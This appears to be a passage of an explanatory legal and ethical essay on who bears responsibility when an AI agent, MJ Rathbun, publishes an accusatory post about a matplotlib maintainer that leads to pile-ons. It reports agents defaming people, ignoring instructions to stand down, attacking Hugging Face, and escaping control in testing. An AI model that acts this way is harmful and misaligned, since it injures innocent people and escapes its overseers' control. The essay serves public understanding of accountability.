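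If California's AB 316 applied to the matplotlib case, the operator couldn't escape liability just by saying that the agent had acted alone. They could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable. An operator facing a claim over a pile-on could also argue that the people who sent the threats were partly at fault, because the law still allows evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person".

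### The model developer

A model developer is an appealing defendant because it has money and is easy to find. It also trained the system that generated the words, and one improvement to a model can prevent attacks by thousands of agents. The main argument against holding the developer responsible is that it was too far removed from the attack. It didn't give MJ Rathbun a blog or tell the agent not to stand down, and nobody has established which developer's model wrote the post.

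Existing defamation suits mostly concern chatbots that answer questions, which makes them easier cases than an agent with an independent operator. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist who had asked about a lawsuit that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) explains that the journalist knew ChatGPT might invent things, so a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The court also found that Walters had failed to show fault or recoverable damages. The reasonable-reader argument wouldn't help much with a post like MJ Rathbun's, because its readers hadn't accepted a chatbot's warnings and some of them believed it.

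*Starbuck v. Google LLC* has gone better for the plaintiff. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over 22 statements Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including claims that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man in the leg. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show that anyone else received the statements. Starbuck cited two people who had approached him about them, and a response from Google's AI that supposedly said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that the response was unreliable because Starbuck himself accuses the AI of constant fabrication.

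The ruling lets Starbuck's suit against Google proceed but doesn't decide whether Google is liable. Delaware allows a case to proceed if success is possible, and Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck has also told the court about death threats and his fear of an attack by someone who believes the accusations. Because he sued for defamation, these bear on the harm he suffered and aren't a separate claim that Google is responsible for people who threaten him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped his earlier suit over false statements by Meta's chatbot, so that suit will not produce a ruling.

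Starbuck's case also suggests a way around the intent gap. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that a court looks for actual malice in the company, not the AI. Starbuck says he had been warning Google publicly since December 2023 and that its lawyers received his letters in July and August 2025, before most of the statements in the lawsuit. If he is right, Google's staff knew about the problem while its software kept repeating the accusations. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who receives a complaint about an agent's post and leaves it online. It wouldn't help someone attacked only once, before anyone could complain.

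A German court has gone further against Google, whose AI Overview had falsely connected two publishers with scams and subscription traps. The publishers sent Google a demand to stop, and Google didn't respond appropriately. The Regional Court of Munich then issued a temporary injunction. Techdirt's *liability* page reports that the court treated the summary as Google's own content and Google as directly responsible. The order covers the tool's statements about the publishers, not anything readers might do to them.

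### Whether an agent's conduct is foreseeable

Foreseeability is central to the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

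This argument puts the fault in an earlier human decision. It requires showing that OpenAI knew its agents were unpredictable and failed to contain them, not that it wanted them to attack Hugging Face. A target could make the same argument against an operator who gives a combative agent a blog and stops reading its reports. But OpenAI was both the developer of the models and the operator of the agents. The argument is weaker against a developer that sold access to a model and had no control over what a customer's agent could publish. It is also weaker against a hobbyist in February 2026, who didn't have dozens of earlier incidents to learn from.

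California's suit against OpenAI is at an early stage, and it alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not defamation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Even if the state wins on every claim, that wouldn't establish that an AI company must pay for harassment by people who read an agent's post.

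In the same month, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over conduct that included something closer to an accusation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a false report to the Philadelphia police among its examples of agents acting without human control. The news story it cites describes a false tip from an Anthropic model about an unsolved murder. The police could check the tip before acting, whereas an agent that published the same claim would have sent it to people with no duty to check it.

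### The authors of the agent software

OpenClaw's developers made it easy to run an agent that publishes without asking for approval. They also probably supplied much of the wording in MJ Rathbun's soul document. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog said that when a text prompt is the only safety layer, the agent can ignore it.

In the developers' defense, the software is free and has many legitimate uses. Dania Durnas of the security company Aikido, whom Shambaugh quotes, argues that it is "only useful when it's dangerous", since removing its powers would turn it back into a chatbot. The operator also added "Don't stand down", or at least allowed the agent to add it. The fairest criticism of the developers is about the default settings. Requiring approval by default for posts about named people would be a small burden, and an operator who turned that setting off would have made a clear choice.

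The revised EU Product Liability Directive deals with software more directly than American law does. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't cover MJ Rathbun. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which probably protects volunteers who contribute to OpenClaw. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw could still be liable, as could a developer that supplies a model commercially.

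The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but not damage to reputation, so a housing clerk diagnosed with an anxiety disorder after a pile-on might have a claim, while Shambaugh, who said the attack didn't bother him, would not. A third person's contribution to the damage also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. This is one of the few rules that could make someone pay for harm done partly by a crowd. The clerk would first have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her illness. A national court might decide that the senders' free choices broke the causal link.

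In the United States, state officials are trying similar claims over chatbots. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit alleging negligence and strict liability. That suit concerns harm to people who chose to use ChatGPT, whereas someone an agent accuses has usually never used that agent.

### Hosts and generated text

GitHub could have removed the attack when the operator did not. It probably knows more than anyone else about who opened the account. But GitHub didn't write the post, and it had no easy way to judge a dispute about a code review.

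Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, American courts generally can't treat a website, or one of its users, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that this protects a host whether it leaves a post up or removes it. It makes little difference to GitHub that software wrote the post, because the post came from an account holder.

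Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information at issue. Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that it offers no protection for AI-generated content. That seems right for a developer whose model invents a crime, because the false claim didn't exist until the model generated it. An operator might argue that the developer provided the words and the operator was merely a user who passed them on. It would be strange if that argument succeeded, since the operator built the blog and told the agent to fill it, but no court seems to have ruled on the point.

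A platform that runs its own AI tool can be both a host and a creator of content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people suing over scam advertisements alleged that Meta's tools had generated some of the content. Writing in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that the court accepted this as a plausible reason to treat Meta as the creator of text or images the scammers hadn't specifically requested. They caution that the court was only deciding whether the case could continue and that its decision doesn't bind other courts. If other judges agree with it, X would have trouble using Section 230 to defend Grok's false claim that Michael Mallinson was a murder suspect, although X could still use it for the users who repeated the claim.

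Courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a lawsuit, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). In August 2026, a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will mean long and costly lawsuits for services large and small. Hosts will probably respond by removing accusations, including true ones, as soon as someone complains.

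### Amplifiers and members of the crowd

An amplifier may be the first human to read an agent's accusation. When a newspaper publishes a claim, readers can assume that a reporter or editor looked at it. The owner of the account with 200,000 followers that shared the post about the housing clerk could not assume this, at least if the post's author was visibly an AI. The owner could have looked up the council minutes or not shared the link. Amplifiers of agents therefore have more moral responsibility than amplifiers of people who checked their facts.

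The best defence for amplifiers is that ordinary conversation would be impossible if everyone had to verify every link. American law largely accepts this argument. Section 230 protects users who pass on other people's material, but it doesn't cover false claims they add themselves. The word "unbelievable" adds no factual claim, so the clerk would probably have no case against the account's owner.

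The people who send abuse are the easiest to blame. Each wrote a message knowing what it said, and so acted with intent. A sender who threatened the clerk committed the same wrong whether an agent, a neighbour or a newspaper accused her. Being deceived does not excuse a threat, but it partly excuses a civil complaint about buried reports, which would have been reasonable if the story had been true.

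Pursuing hundreds of senders is rarely practical, though, and few of the newer legal developments help with that.

| Law or case | Position in early December 2026 | Does it reach the crowd's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force | No; defendants can still point to other people's fault |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment for OpenAI | No; only the AI's words |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Not dismissed in July; no finding of liability | Only as part of the harm from the AI's words |
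| Munich ruling on AI Overview | Temporary injunction | No; only the AI's words |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Survived a motion to dismiss | No; only content the AI tool created |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December | Possibly, for psychological injury from a defective product |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November | No; it concerns agents' cyberattacks |

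The strongest existing rules about crowds deal with human instigators, such as Andrew Anglin, who asked his readers for a "troll storm". Singapore's definition of instigation depends on what a statement tends to cause rather than what its author intended. That would suit agents well, but that part of the law is not yet in force.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed a version of the intent gap long before OpenClaw. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame them, and that the machine can't properly be blamed either, so nobody is responsible. He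 argued that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

MJ Rathbun seems to fit this description. Its operator couldn't have predicted the post, and its soul document may have changed without their noticing.

One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to run something unpredictable. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but knows enough to keep it on a lead. Likewise, the operator needed only to realise that a combative agent with a blog might write something unfair about someone, not that it would attack Shambaugh. This reply covers most of the matplotlib case, but it works less well if an operator took sensible precautions and the agent made a false accusation anyway.

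In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues instead that machines such as self-driving cars usually act in collaboration with humans, who set their goals and can supervise, stop or update the machines. Those humans are therefore the natural people to hold responsible. The argument fits the operator who set MJ Rathbun's goals and received its reports. The operator did little supervising, which is awkward for Nyholm's view, but a supervisor can be blamed for failing to supervise.

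Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish between deserving blame, owing other people an explanation, answering to the public for the use of power, and having a duty to prevent harm. In the matplotlib case, blame is fairly easy to assign because the operator was careless. The lack of an explanation is a more serious problem, because even the operator claimed not to know why the agent wrote the post.

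Some harm may be nobody's fault. If a careful operator's agent falsely accuses the clerk despite good safeguards, that may be an accident. She has still suffered a loss, and a society can decide that the operator or an insurer should pay for it even if nobody behaved badly.

### Complicity and small contributions

Members of a crowd have a different excuse, which is that their individual messages made no difference. If 300 people wrote to the clerk, 299 messages would have frightened her about as much.

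In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects the excuse that one person's contribution made no difference, using the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have destroyed the city even if any one crew had been absent. Kutz argues that each crew member is still accountable for the destruction because each intentionally took part in what the group did together, however little they contributed.

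This fits people who go to a target's page to join in punishing her. It fits less well with someone who writes one criticism without knowing about the others, and it fits the operator worst. If their account is true, MJ Rathbun's operator wasn't trying to take part in any attack, so they were careless rather than complicit. They came closer to complicity when they learned of the post and left it up, though even then they may only have wanted to watch.

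Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) without relying on a shared plan. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim, who each press a button a thousand times. Each press increases the victim's pain too slightly to notice, but together the presses cause agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button only once, which adds the same tiny amount to the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit argued that each torturer still acts wrongly, since an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

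A pile-on of mildly rude messages works much the same way. But Parfit's principle applies to people who know that enough others are doing the same, and senders of private emails may not know this. A person who can see 300 hostile replies and adds another has no such excuse. A true criticism may also have some value, unlike the press of a torturer's button. That value can justify making the criticism publicly, but it seldom justifies sending it to someone who has already received hundreds.

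An operator whose agent accuses 1,000 people can't excuse each post as a negligible risk, because the same person runs the agent that makes all of them.

### Blaming the operator and the crowd

Blaming the operator need not reduce the crowd's blame, though people sometimes argue as if there were a fixed amount to divide between them. Parfit criticised the similar mistake of assuming that each person's part in a joint result is the total divided by the number of people. If two people independently decide to threaten the clerk, neither becomes half as guilty because the other made the same decision.

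The operator and the crowd committed different wrongs. The operator let an agent publish an unchecked accusation, and some people in the crowd chose to threaten a stranger. If the operator had ordered the post, the operator would be more to blame, but the blame for the threats would not change.

Damages are different, because a victim shouldn't be paid more than once for the same loss. Courts may divide the damages by assigning each defendant a percentage of fault, adding up to 100. A court that makes an operator pay 60% of the clerk's losses hasn't found that the people who threatened her were only partly to blame for their threats.

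### What a target can do about an anonymous operator

Operators' liability is hard to enforce when the target can't find the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator remained anonymous even after coming forward. Shambaugh has called for rules both on operators' liability and on tracing agents to their owners.

An American target can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the host to hand over an email or internet address. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), for example, Delaware's Supreme Court required the plaintiff to show enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment on the points he could prove without knowing who the speaker was. This requirement protects whistle-blowers from powerful people who want their names. It would also be an obstacle for Shambaugh, because so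 much of the attack on him was arguably opinion.

Many American states allow only a year to file a defamation suit, so the deadline there for suing over the attack on Shambaugh would be February 2027. In California and some other states, a target who sues over speech on a public issue and loses at an early stage may have to pay the other side's legal costs.

A target should therefore save evidence before asking anyone to remove it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive. He also asked anyone claiming to be the operator to prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. A host can remove the accusation from public view and still preserve a private copy as a record.

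Other remedies don't require the operator's name. A target can complain to the host, and in the European Union a host that learns of illegal content may lose its legal protection if it doesn't act promptly. Europeans can also ask search engines to stop showing certain results for their names. If a chatbot or search summary repeats the accusation, the company behind it is easy to identify, and a written complaint may later help prove that the company knew about it. Threats should go to the police, who may find it much easier to trace someone who wrote from a personal account than to trace the agent's operator.
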